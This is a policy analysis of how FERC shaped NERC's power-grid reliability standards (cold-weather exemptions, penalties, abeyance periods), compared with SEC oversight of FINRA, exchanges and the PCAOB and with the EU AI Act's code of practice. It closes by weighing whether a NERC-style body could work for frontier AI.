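Exemptions were the main weakness of EOP-012-1. An owner could claim one by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, but the standard didn't define these constraints or specify who should receive the declaration. An owner that thought heaters were too expensive could declare a commercial constraint and skip them. In FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023), the commissioners worried that owners might profit by "avoiding the purpose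 of the Standard altogether." They gave NERC 12 months to write objective criteria and name someone to receive the declarations.

FERC also criticized NERC for giving existing plants 60 months from approval to install freeze protection. That would have put the deadline in 2028, 17 years after the first warning. Those plants had to be able to run at the threshold temperature for only one hour, which FERC considered too short. Some commenters wanted FERC to remand the standard, but it declined because even this version improved on the 2021 rules.

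Utility Dive (2023) reported that the industry voted down a revision in late 2023 and that the chair of NERC's board warned the board might have to act on its own. A later draft passed, and NERC filed it as EOP-012-2 on the day of FERC's deadline. The new version replaced the undefined constraints with criteria, but one criterion excused owners from measures they could not take at a "reasonable cost consistent with good business practices." FERC pointed out that nobody had defined these terms and that NERC was poorly placed to judge a company's economic choices.

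NERC had also left compliance checks to its ordinary audits. In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024), FERC noted that only a handful of plant owners are audited each year, and the audits don't cover every standard. FERC also calculated that a plant that froze could take about 30 months to fix the cause, or about 54 if it needed new equipment. With 54 months, a plant that froze one February could legally go through four more winters with the same fault.

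FERC approved the new version but gave NERC nine months to make five changes, saying the problems were "not new issues." The regional grid operators' council had asked for a remand, but a remand would have let the even weaker EOP-012-1 take effect in October 2024.

### Cost and plants not built for cold

Many plant owners sell power in competitive markets, without a regulator to guarantee that customers will cover the cost of a retrofit. A group of competitive Texas generators asked FERC to accept the lack of such a guarantee as a reason for an exemption. FERC refused because this would have amounted to "a blanket waiver" for every plant without regulated rates. Other generators wanted FERC to open a case on how they could recover their costs. Publicly owned utilities and their allies opposed special payments, which they said could undercut competitive markets. FERC replied that rates were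 a matter for separate proceedings.

The grid operators' council had suggested taking cost out of the standard while making sure that owners could recover what they spent. FERC ordered the first change but left cost recovery to later cases. It could reasonably keep rates out of a reliability standard, but this left companies with their main reason for resisting. An owner that must pay for heaters and may never earn the money back still has reason to vote against a strict draft, or to seek an exemption once it passes.

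Generators also disputed the rule's legal basis, arguing that Section 215 covers the operation of existing plants within their equipment's limits and doesn't allow NERC to order retrofits. FERC answered that the law excludes requirements to enlarge plants or build new ones, but not requirements to protect existing equipment.

However, the Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive generators, told FERC that the exemptions in EOP-012-1 were too broad, because owners that avoided the expense of winterizing would gain an advantage over those that complied. Strict limits on exemptions can therefore benefit the companies that winterize.

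NERC had a more persuasive argument about plants not designed for severe cold. If a retrofit costs too much, the owner may retire the plant or stop running it in winter, leaving the grid with less power when it is most needed. FERC accepted part of this argument. It allowed less demanding requirements for existing plants than for new ones, and it agreed to exempt plants that don't normally run below freezing, even if operators might call on them in an emergency. It wanted to limit exceptions based on cost to a short list of specific circumstances, such as when a plant was due to retire within two years.

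### A standard without a passing vote

NERC's attempt to meet the 2024 directives failed two ballots. The second draft received 44.54% of the weighted vote, about two percentage points more than the first and far short of the 67% it needed. It would have failed even under Section 321's 60% threshold. NERC had already held a technical conference on FERC's directives, but it didn't have much effect on the vote.

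NERC (2025) announced on January 10 that its board had invoked Section 321 to finish the standard without another ballot. The board told the Standards Committee to prepare a draft with help from stakeholders and NERC's staff, and to post it for 45 days of public comment. NERC filed EOP-012-3 on April 10, two weeks after FERC's deadline of March 27.

The cold-weather case is better evidence for the override than the ride-through standard, which the board had got through by loosening it until the voters agreed. EOP-012-3 met FERC's main demands by dropping the references to cost, listing the acceptable grounds for exemptions and requiring approval of each exemption. FERC had suggested either a list or an approval process, and NERC included both. A plant that freezes must now complete its repairs before the next December, as FERC had also suggested. The version that passed an industry ballot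 had not solved these problems.

But the industry's concerns shaped the text. FERC had suggested a 24-month deadline for fixing similar plants, and NERC allowed up to 36 months after the event. FERC had given the example of exempting plants due to retire within two years, and NERC extended that to three. Wind turbine towers can qualify for an exemption for design limits if they are manufactured before October 2029 and running before October 2031. That covers many turbines not yet built, although NERC said the exemption should not last indefinitely.

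The grid operators' council and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected to two of the listed grounds for exemption. These let an owner seek an exemption if freeze protection would make it retire a plant early without an acceptable replacement, or cancel an unfinished one. Both groups thought such claims would be hard to verify because they depend on the owner's finances and plans. The objection is sound, but the idea for these grounds came from FERC, which had offered similar examples in 2024.

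In FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), the commissioners approved the standard on September 18 and declined to order more changes. They thought that after more than four years of revisions, giving companies the certainty of a settled rule was more important than making small improvements to it. But they required NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, on how many exemptions the regional bodies approve, how much generation these cover and whether the bodies apply the criteria consistently.

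FERC also moved the standard's start date up to October 1, 2025. NERC had planned for January 2026, when winter would already be under way. An agency that cannot edit a standard's requirements can therefore still decide when companies must start following them.

### Which failures a stronger power would have cured

Cold-weather rules were delayed partly because the industry didn't draft a standard after 2011, FERC didn't order one before the 2021 storm, and the eventual drafts had loose exemptions.

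FERC already had the power to order a winterization standard by a deadline. It could have done so in 2011, or in 2013 when NERC dropped the project. The physical-security standard shows how quickly NERC could respond to such an order. If the ballot body had then refused to pass a draft, NERC's board could have used Section 321. FERC did not try this route, and the power to write the standard itself would only have given it a second one.

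That makes FERC's inaction harder to blame on the law. An agency that doesn't order a rule might not write one either. The best argument for letting FERC write the rules itself is that it would have had less excuse to wait. As things stood, it could reasonably wait for the result whenever NERC had a guideline or project under way. This is plausible, but nothing in FERC's later orders shows that it held back for this reason. Congress could address the problem more directly by requiring FERC, within a fixed time after a joint investigation, either to order a standard or to explain publicly why it would not.

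The power to edit the standards would have helped FERC most with the exemptions. FERC identified the main flaws in February 2023, but the tighter text took effect in October 2025. With that power, FERC could have used its first order to name someone to check exemptions and to set a maximum repair time. It would still have needed engineers to decide which technical limits deserved an exemption. FERC's own suggestions on retirement and cancellation also show that an agency can write a vague exemption.

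The delay at this stage probably did less damage than it might seem. EOP-012-1 never took effect because EOP-012-2 replaced it first. EOP-012-2 was in force for only a year before EOP-012-3 replaced it in October 2025, the month its duty to protect existing plants was due to start. The earlier delay, from the end of the first project in mid-2013 to the 2021 storm, lasted more than seven and a half years. A power to edit could have saved part of the two and a half years after February 2023, but FERC already had the authority to issue a directive that could have prevented much of the earlier delay.

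## Penalties and settlements under existing standards

Penalties push companies to follow a standard, while directives and remands change what it requires. But penalties can still affect how strict the rules are in practice. A company may settle a case by promising more than the standard requires, but companies that fear penalties may vote against strict drafts.

### Who can penalize whom

The regional bodies impose most penalties on NERC's behalf, and NERC must file a notice of each one with FERC. Under Section 215(e), the company then has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can start one itself. FERC can also penalize a company directly.

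The original ceiling was $1 million per violation per day, according to FERC. The 2025 ceiling of $1,584,648 still applied in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. At this rate, a company that broke two requirements for 30 days could in theory owe about $95 million.

Actual penalties are usually far smaller, because the law says a penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take account of the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. NERC and the regional bodies calculate each penalty by considering how much danger a breach of the requirement could cause and how far the company fell short of the requirement. In October 2009, NERC filed 564 penalties at once for older and relatively minor violations. First and Faugust report that 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

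FERC can also penalize the bodies that enforce the standards. Under a federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, it can fine NERC, withdraw NERC's certification or suspend a regional body's authority.

### Nearly every case settles

NERC published 1,025 violations in one series of spreadsheets between 2011 and 2020, and all but 44 (about 4%) were settled. FERC has fully reheard the facts of only one NERC penalty, a $52,000 penalty that it upheld in 2015. In a handful of other cases, nobody disputed the facts and FERC decided a legal question.

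In 2006 FERC planned to receive the settlements only for information, but in 2008 it decided to review them like any other penalty. NERC now sends FERC a batch of penalties each month, and FERC has consistently replied that it will not review them further.

Settling saves everyone time, but as a result FERC seldom rules on what a disputed requirement means. Judges often make a vague law clearer, and sometimes stricter, by applying it to one case after another. This seldom happens with grid standards, so a vague requirement tends to stay vague until NERC redrafts it.

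### The Florida blackout

On February 26, 2008, an engineer from Florida Power and Light was testing a faulty switch at a substation in western Miami. He turned off both layers of protection that would have isolated a short circuit there. He told the dispatcher about only one, and the dispatcher later said he had not understood that any protection was off. The equipment ran without either layer for about 37 minutes. When the dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request, the switch failed and caused a short circuit, which more distant equipment took 1.7 seconds to clear. The disturbance knocked out 22 transmission lines and 4,300 megawatts of generation. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power for up to three hours.

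The company agreed to a $25 million penalty in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009). It paid $10 million each to the US Treasury and NERC. It could spend the remaining $5 million on its own grid, but only on measures that went beyond the standards and its other promises in the settlement. FERC and NERC staff had to approve the projects, and the company had to hand over any money it had not committed within three years.

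The company also promised to train operators in the risks of switching off protection, hire two more engineers to study the grid, and inspect a range of older switches for similar defects. An outside firm would audit its compliance after a year. Separately, the company was adding backup protection for transformers at the Miami substation and eight similar ones. It had studied a short circuit at the Miami substation in 2001 and decided that the transformer there didn't need backup protection. It presumably reversed that decision because of the blackout, although the settlement describes the work as part of the company's ongoing improvements.

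FERC and NERC alleged violations in seven groups of standards, including those on communications, training and protective equipment. The company admitted no violations, and FERC did not identify any specific standard. Two of the three commissioners who voted on the settlement, Spitzer and Moeller, supported it but objected to this omission. Spitzer wrote that FERC had provided "no meaningful information" on why the company's actions broke the rules. This was a serious flaw in the first large reliability penalty for a major outage. Although the $5 million could improve one company's grid, other utilities could not tell from the settlement which requirements they might be misreading.

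The case also showed why FERC needs to be able to investigate on its own. Florida's regional body was responsible for both enforcing the standards and overseeing the reliability of the state's grid in real time. Florida Power and Light's control-room staff did the second job under contract. If FERC had left enforcement to the regional body, that body would have had to judge its own contractor. The regional body later paid $350,000 over the same blackout, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Approves Stipulation and Consent Agreement with FRCC* (2010).

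### The Southwest blackout

On September 8, 2011, more than 5 million people in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California lost power, some for as long as 12 hours. The investigation led to six settlements.

National Law Review reported that Arizona Public Service had not done a separate study on September 7 of how its network would cope on September 8, and had not coordinated its daily studies with its neighbors. The company neither admitted nor denied the violations. FERC found that one of those neighbors, a public utility in California called the Imperial Irrigation District, had violated 10 requirements in four standards on planning and operating transmission, partly by failing to coordinate with neighboring systems. According to Utility Dive, Imperial conceded that these were "serious deficiencies".

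In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014), Imperial accepted a $12 million penalty but paid only $3 million to the Treasury and NERC. It agreed to invest the other $9 million in its local grid, according to WTOP's *Utility to pay 12m over massive 2011 blackout* (2014). FERC reduced the penalty because Imperial had cooperated, avoided a hearing and had "an effective compliance program". The last reason is surprising because Imperial had violated 10 requirements.

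| Company | Total penalty | Paid to the Treasury and NERC | Left for the company to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Power and Light (2009) | $25 million | $20 million | $5 million (20%) |
| Arizona Public Service (2014) | $3.25 million | $2 million | $1.25 million (38%) |
| Imperial Irrigation District (2014) | $12 million | $3 million | $9 million (75%) |

Letting a company spend part of its penalty on improving the grid does more for the public than sending all of it to the Treasury. It may also produce improvements that no standard could require, since Section 215 doesn't let FERC or NERC order a company to build new lines or power plants. But the company owns the new equipment, so the penalty costs it less than the full amount.

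The last of the six settlements was with WECC, which had also been the West's real-time reliability coordinator. FERC (2015) announced that WECC had agreed to a $16 million penalty. By then a separate organization, Peak Reliability, had taken over as coordinator.

### A penalty needs a rule to enforce

Promises made in a settlement bind only the company that makes them. Florida Power and Light's settlement did not require any other utility to add backup protection or hire engineers. NERC has to change the standard to raise the minimum for all utilities.

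A penalty, however large, also cannot make up for a missing or lenient rule. When power plants froze in Texas in February 2021, no winterization standard existed for their owners to violate. Even if EOP-012-1 had been in force, its loose exemptions would have left little to punish.

FERC had counted on enforcement to catch poor risk assessments under the physical-security standard, and enforcement staff did later find owners whose technical studies were too weak to comply. NERC recorded these as violations, so the standard was enforceable to some extent despite its vague text. But NERC's *Supplemental Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024) attributed the inconsistent studies to a lack of detail in the requirement itself. Penalizing individual owners would not have made clear to the others what kind of study to do.

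### Concentrating on serious violations

At first, the regional bodies treated every violation with the same rigor. Even a minor one with no fine needed a settlement, a formal repair plan, proof of the repairs and the original evidence. More than 1,200 violations were reported in 2008 alone, and a large backlog built up. FERC worried that the backlog could undermine the purpose of the law, and in 2010 it encouraged NERC to handle small violations more like parking tickets.

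NERC has since moved to risk-based enforcement, in which the effort spent on a case depends on the risk it poses. From 2012, it could list minor violations in a spreadsheet that briefly described each one and its fix. From 2015, regional bodies could also treat a minimal-risk violation as a "compliance exception", which carries no penalty but still requires the company to fix the problem. They had resolved 8,627 violations this way by August 2024, according to NERC (2024).

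| Violations from January 2020 to early November 2024 | NERC's figure |
|---|---|
| Reported by the companies themselves | About 85% |
| Resolved as compliance exceptions | 74% |
| Fixed before the company reported them | 43% |
| Fixed within a year of the report, or earlier | 84% |
| Average time to process a compliance exception | More than 16 months |

The high rate of self-reporting is a good argument for leniency. If a company expected a fine for every mistake, it would have less reason to look for mistakes and admit them. Regional staff would also have less time for dangerous cases. They already spend a lot of time on small ones, partly because they send companies questions that FERC or NERC once asked about a different case. NERC wants to cut the average processing time to 180 days.

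NERC also points out that it withdrew only 13 of 4,884 compliance exceptions at the request of FERC's staff, which it calls a 99.7% success rate. FERC's staff rarely disagreed with how NERC handled the violations it knew about, but the rate doesn't cover violations that companies missed or hid. An 85% rate of self-reporting could mean that companies are honest or that auditors find little. In 2014, FERC said it was hard to tell how much the spreadsheet program had directly helped reliability.

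FERC has limited how far NERC can take this approach. In 2017, it refused to let NERC stop publishing violations that companies had logged themselves or extend compliance exceptions to some moderate-risk cases. In 2022, it rejected a plan to replace the monthly review of compliance exceptions with periodic samples and to drop the minimum audit schedule for the organizations that operate the grid. Drafters can also use a full public record to see which requirements many companies break or misunderstand.

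### Fear of penalties and the industry's vote

NERC told FERC in November 2024 that companies' concern about "compliance risk" was one reason its standards took so long to write. It quoted its chief executive, Jim Robb, who had told a FERC conference that even minor violations burden companies for a long time, because they have to answer data requests, keep the violation on their books and report it to their boards. Robb said this "naturally impedes their appetite for more requirements". It also leads to a "demand for perfection" in new drafts, because companies want to know exactly how to comply.

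Companies' reluctance to take on new requirements makes standards weaker, but their wish for certainty can make them clearer. Suppose a draft told companies to inspect a device "often enough to find faults". A company might inspect it every three years, and an auditor might then decide that it should have done so every year. To avoid the risk of a penalty, the company would want a fixed interval in the text, but it would probably vote for three years over one, which would make the rule precise but undemanding.

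However, companies don't always want precision, and vague wording appeals to them when they expect ambiguity to be resolved in their favor. Pepco opposed the undefined word "widespread", but most of those polled on ride-through preferred a definition that NERC considered too unclear.

NERC's account is plausible, since it has seen hundreds of ballots, but it gave no figures on how many people vote no because they fear penalties. It also wanted FERC to accept less paperwork for minor violations, so it had a reason to emphasize the link between penalties and no votes. The cost of compliance is a simpler explanation for much of the opposition. Generator owners opposing the cold-weather rules, for example, argued openly about who would pay for retrofits.

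Most violations bring no fine, so companies may worry more about the paperwork than about fines. If so, NERC could reduce their resistance by closing minor cases faster, without treating serious ones more leniently.

### A period without enforcement

NERC's other remedy is an "abeyance period", a limited time after a standard takes effect during which the regional bodies will not record violations by companies trying in good faith to comply. A standard may qualify if it is urgent and either new or heavily revised. It should also involve new technology, a problem with no agreed best practice, or a lot of technical complexity. NERC decides whether to consider a period for a draft before the first ballot, so voters can take it into account, but they don't vote on the period itself.

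NERC defines good faith as a sincere intention to comply, based on a "reasonable and serious assessment" of how the standard applies to the company. During the period, staff watch how companies carry out the standard and look for wording that needs to change. Robb argued that this would remove much of the danger quickly and leave perfecting the standard to the next round of drafting.

This is a better concession than a permanently weaker text, because the period ends and the requirement remains. However, the same companies would normally vote on the next revision and might use it to loosen the rule. They could also bargain over the length of the period. The American Public Power Association and three other industry groups supported the plan in their *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2024), but wanted NERC to consult companies closely on which standards get a period and how long it lasts.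 NERC has said that a period should be short enough to keep companies interested in fixing any flaws.

The first standard with an abeyance period was EOP-012-3, the latest cold-weather rule. The period covers the temperature that each plant must be able to withstand and the requirements based on it. RTO Insider's *NERC Compliance Director Clarifies New Abeyance Rule* reported that a NERC manager wanted such periods to be rare. Crews's *Abeyance*, a presentation for companies in WECC's region, explains that an owner must contact WECC, complete a form and make the case that it acted in good faith, which it can support with the data, assumptions and internal checks behind its calculation. NERC's board finished EOP-012-3 without an industry ballot, so this first use can't show whether an abeyance period wins votes.

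FERC accepted the performance report to which NERC had attached the plan, but did not discuss the plan in detail. NERC said it could carry out the plan without changing its rules. FERC can still consider each abeyance period when NERC files the relevant standard, and it keeps its own power to penalize companies.

NERC has also relaxed enforcement of the ride-through standard, which took effect for larger plants on October 1, 2026. A month earlier, ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies, told companies in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) that NERC had issued guidance on when enforcement staff may be lenient about the standard's design requirements. ReliabilityFirst explained that too few qualified manufacturers and vendors were available for every owner to finish the work on time.

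Fines would not increase the number of qualified vendors, so some leniency is reasonable. But NERC had already loosened this standard to get it through the ballot. Although the new guidance doesn't change the text, it means some plants may not meet even the relaxed requirements on time.

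## Agencies that can rewrite the rule themselves

Directives, remands and penalties all leave the wording of a grid standard to NERC. Some other agencies can change the wording themselves, either by editing a private body's rule or by issuing their own when that body produces a poor one or none. They don't have to choose, as FERC does, between approving a weak standard and keeping an older one.

| Who drafts | Who reviews | What the reviewer may do about a weak text |
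|---|---|---|
| NERC, for the power grid | FERC | Send it back or order a new one |
| FINRA, for brokers, and the stock exchanges | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Add to it or delete from it |
| A public board, for company audits | SEC | Add to it or delete from it |
| Appointed experts, for the EU's code on general-purpose AI | European Commission | Issue common rules instead |
| European standards bodies, for high-risk uses of AI | European Commission | Issue "common specifications" instead |

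### Editing the rules of brokers and exchanges

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private nonprofit, writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Stock exchanges make rules for their members and for the companies they list. FINRA and the exchanges are self-regulatory organizations, and every broker-dealer must belong to one (SEC 2004). Section 215 resembles this system but has no counterpart to section 19(c) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an organization's rules.

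The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. Suppose FINRA required brokers to test their backup systems every three years and the SEC wanted yearly tests. The SEC would have to publish the new wording with its reasons and take written and oral comments. If it adopted the change, it would have to explain its conclusions on any disputed facts. The new wording would then count as FINRA's own rule, so FINRA would have to enforce it.

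The SEC's position is weaker than FERC's in one respect. The SEC normally has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to approve a proposed rule, disapprove it or open proceedings. If it misses its deadlines, the rule takes effect as if the SEC had approved it, whereas a grid standard becomes binding only if FERC approves it.

The SEC has seldom rewritten an industry rule. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it, as the Cato Institute recounts. Jennings (1964), in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, called the agency "a rather tame watchdog". In its first thirty years, it altered an exchange's existing rules only once, in 1941, after the New York Stock Exchange refused to let its members do certain business on regional exchanges.

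In 1975 Congress extended the power from a list of subjects to almost all the organizations' rules. A University of Cincinnati list of SEC rules shows four made under section 19(c) since then. Two cover members' trading away from their exchange, one covers options listed on several exchanges, and one covers shareholders' votes. The SEC has therefore used the power mainly on how markets compete, which is little evidence of how it would work for safety rules.

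Outright refusals are also rare. Hammond (2016), a legal scholar who compared the SEC with FERC, cites a federal audit that found only one disapproval of a rule between 2009 and 2011. When the SEC has concerns, FINRA usually agrees to more time and the two negotiate. For example, FINRA filed a rule on day traders' borrowing in December 2025 and then amended it. The SEC approved the amended text in April 2026 (*Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval*). In May the SEC opened proceedings on a rule about investment projections, and FINRA (2026) said it expected to file amendments.

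Hammond is skeptical of these negotiations because the public sees a formal comment period but not the bargaining. An amendment might strengthen a rule or merely settle a complaint from brokers, so the number of amendments, like the number of FERC's directives, is a poor measure of strictness.

### One share, one vote

The voting-rights rule shows the editing power used to its fullest. For 60 years the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to give every common share an equal vote. In 1984 General Motors announced a new class of stock with half a vote per share, and the exchange didn't enforce its rule. Its chairman said it could not keep the requirement while companies could move to rival exchanges without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reluctant Exchanges Back End to 1 Share, 1 Vote Rule*. The pressure toward a weak rule came from competition between the exchanges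 that wrote the rules rather than from a ballot.

In September 1986 the exchange asked to relax its rule. The SEC held hearings and encouraged the three main stock markets to negotiate a uniform standard. In 1988 it wrote one itself, barring the markets from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. But the Los Angeles Times' *1-Share, 1-Vote Securities Rule Adopted by SEC* reported that the commissioners had "substantially watered down" the rule before adopting it by four votes to one. They added exceptions and a clause that apparently protected companies that already had shares with unequal voting rights. An agency that writes a rule itself can therefore make the same kinds of concessions as a drafting team.

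The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule and won. The D.C. Circuit judges in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990) accepted that the SEC could review any exchange rule, but held that its changes to those rules had to serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC relied mainly on the Act's section on proxies, through which absent shareholders vote. The judges thought Congress had wanted shareholders to be well informed when they voted, and had left the distribution of voting power to state law. They saw no "firebreak" that would keep the SEC from controlling corporate governance in general.

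An agency can therefore edit a rule only to serve the purposes of the statute that gives it that power. It would have a strong legal case for tightening a safety rule if Congress had plainly made it responsible for that kind of safety, but a weak one if it had to infer that responsibility from a law about something else.

The SEC got much of what it wanted anyway. In February 1994 it asked the three markets to adopt a specific text, which Lipton (1994), a corporate lawyer, sent to his clients. By August all three had filed rules with almost the same opening words. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) describes the new policy as similar to the 1988 rule but more flexible. For instance, companies that already had shares with extra votes could generally issue more of them, which the old rule had usually prevented.

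The court had taken away the SEC's legal basis for imposing the rule, so the markets were not simply giving in to a threat. They still faced pressure from Congress, and the judges had not ruled out other legal grounds. But a common rule also solved the markets' original problem, because companies could no longer escape it by moving from one market to another. An agency can sometimes get a stricter rule by protecting willing rule-writers from laxer rivals.

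### Why courts care about the power to edit

The SEC's power may matter legally even when it goes unused. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not let a private body make binding law unless a government agency remains in charge. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a system in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them.

Hammond found that courts usually ask only whether an agency oversees the private body, not how well. NERC would pass that test easily. But some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to edit the rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a horse-racing law partly because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify a private authority's proposed rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another appeals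 court upheld the amended law in 2023.

FINRA also has a legal problem with enforcement. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit concluded at an early stage of the litigation that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can put a broker out of business. According to the Cato Institute's essay, each added layer of government review takes away some of the speed that is supposed to justify self-regulation.

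The makeup of the drafting body matters too. By Thomas's count, FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. An industry majority would undo a safeguard that dates from a 1996 enforcement case against FINRA's predecessor. If the SEC agrees, it will have more reason to check FINRA's drafts closely.

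### Taking audit standards away from the profession

Congress went further with auditing. Until 2002, a committee of the accountants' professional association wrote the standards for checking companies' accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed, having hidden debts that its auditor failed to expose, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to write the standards and inspect audit firms. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be or have been certified public accountants. Most of the board's money comes from fees on public companies.

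The SEC reviews the board's rules through the same filing process it uses for FINRA's, as the SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) explains. Sarbanes-Oxley also gives the SEC the section 19(c) power over the board's rules, so a public body drafts auditing standards and the SEC can edit them.

Some standards became clearly stricter. The Act required the board to make auditors keep their working papers for seven years, have a second partner review each audit, and test a company's internal controls against error and fraud. But in 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and many stayed in force for about two decades. It also replaced its first standard on internal controls with a less demanding one in 2007, after companies complained about the cost. Ending the profession's control removed one obstacle to strict standards, but the time needed to write new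 ones and the pressure to limit costs remained.

A public board is also exposed to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate left the provision out of the final law. The SEC appointed a new chairman and several new members in early 2026. By then the board had postponed a major standard on audit firms' quality control from December 2025 to December 2026. Industry opposition can weaken such a board through the officials who appoint it, even without a vote on its standards.

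### The EU's code and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission issue its own rules in two situations. Article 56 calls for a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission could issue common rules if the code was not ready by August 2025 or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate. Article 41 covers technical standards, which the Commission normally requests from private European standards bodies. The Commission may issue common specifications if those bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, provided that no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time.

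A company may depart from common specifications if it shows that its own method is at least equivalent, much as NERC may offer an alternative to FERC's suggestion. The Commission must also withdraw the specifications once a published standard covers the same subject.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. About 1,000 companies, researchers and civil-society groups could comment, and the leading developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Developers had no vote, but they could refuse to sign the code because it is voluntary, which gave them some of the leverage that American power companies get from a ballot.

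Google and Meta openly criticized the drafts, the US government also objected, and a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The December 2024 draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final code, published in July 2025, kept four mandatory risk categories: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It requires outside evaluators but excuses a developer that cannot find qualified ones or whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

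The narrower list may partly reflect the experts' own judgment, because discrimination differs from the other dangers and other EU laws already address it. The timing is consistent with the lobbying having influenced the list, but it doesn't show whether the lobbying or the experts' judgment mattered more.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that they comply by other means. In August 2025 the Commission found the code adequate, which removed the main ground for issuing common rules.

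The process went worse for the technical standards, which the Commission requested in 2023 for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties rather than filling the gap with common specifications. Amendments in 2026 moved most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028.

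Article 41 was written partly to deal with late standards, so this is strong evidence that a backup power doesn't guarantee a rule on time. The Commission had reasons to hesitate, since companies needed time to prepare and a hurried specification might have conflicted with the eventual standards. But the standards bodies have now seen that missing a deadline can get them more time instead of a specification written by the Commission.

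### Power in use and power in reserve

A power that an agency rarely uses could still change what the industry submits. The best evidence comes from a 1964 dispute over floor traders, exchange members who bought and sold shares for themselves on the trading floor. An SEC study had recommended banning the practice. Talks with the New York Stock Exchange broke down in March, and the exchange approved milder changes. The SEC rejected these and in April proposed its own rule, which severely restricted floor trading. The exchange then agreed to cooperate and file a plan that matched the SEC's earlier proposals.

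The SEC had had the power to regulate floor trading since 1934 but had never used it to adopt a rule. The exchange changed its position only when it saw a draft rule and believed the SEC would adopt it. Jennings thought that an independent study and pressure from Congress had made the SEC more willing to act. A power that an agency has left unused for decades probably has little effect until something like that study or pressure convinces the industry that the agency will use it.

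Even a believable threat to rewrite a standard has limits, because the drafting body only has to offer a text good enough that rewriting it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose an agency wants yearly inspections and the industry wants them every five years. If the agency would need two years and a court case to impose its own rule, it will probably accept inspections every two or three years. If it could rewrite the rule quickly, it would hold out for more frequent inspections. The hearings and findings that section 19(c) requires may partly explain why the SEC negotiates so much.

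Thomas suggests combining the American models. The agency could order a rule on a given subject by a deadline, as FERC can, and issue its own if the response was inadequate. The grid's history supports this, because FERC's firm deadlines sped up NERC's work. The European delays are a further reason to require the agency to act, or explain why it has not, within a fixed time.

### Rules from an agency without engineers

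Critics often object that an agency will write worse rules than the industry because it knows less. Hammond notes that the major oversight agencies could not take over the work of their self-regulatory organizations without extraordinary increases in staff and budget. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience in supervising such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate AI models for cyber or biological threats. An agency's bad edit to a rule can also do more harm than a weak rule, for example if it leads owners to close power plants that the grid needs in winter.

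The objection is strong against an agency that writes a whole technical standard from scratch, but many edits need far less engineering. Restoring Requirement R8 or naming someone to check cold-weather exemptions would have been fairly simple, unlike choosing the frequency swings a solar farm must withstand. An agency could safely make the simpler changes itself and send the harder ones back with a deadline.

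Lack of expertise is also a problem for an agency that can only approve or reject. If its staff cannot tell whether a two-year interval is safe, they cannot judge the industry's reasons for proposing it either. One way around this is to bring in outside specialists, as the Commission did to draft the EU's code instead of relying on its own staff or the developers. An agency could hire similar experts to review a private body's draft, then publish their proposed changes so industry engineers could criticize them before anything became binding.

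## How far the grid record applies to frontier AI

The argument for an AI standards body modeled on NERC is that, because FERC improved grid standards it was not allowed to write, another agency could do the same for AI. This analogy has four premises.

1. The agency can recognize a weak draft.
2. The agency has a power that binds the drafters.
3. The better text arrives before the harm.
4. The firms themselves lose when one of them fails, so they want each other to be careful.

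To correct a weak standard, an agency needs the skill to spot it and the power and time to change it. The firms' shared interest in safety affects how often the agency will have to step in.

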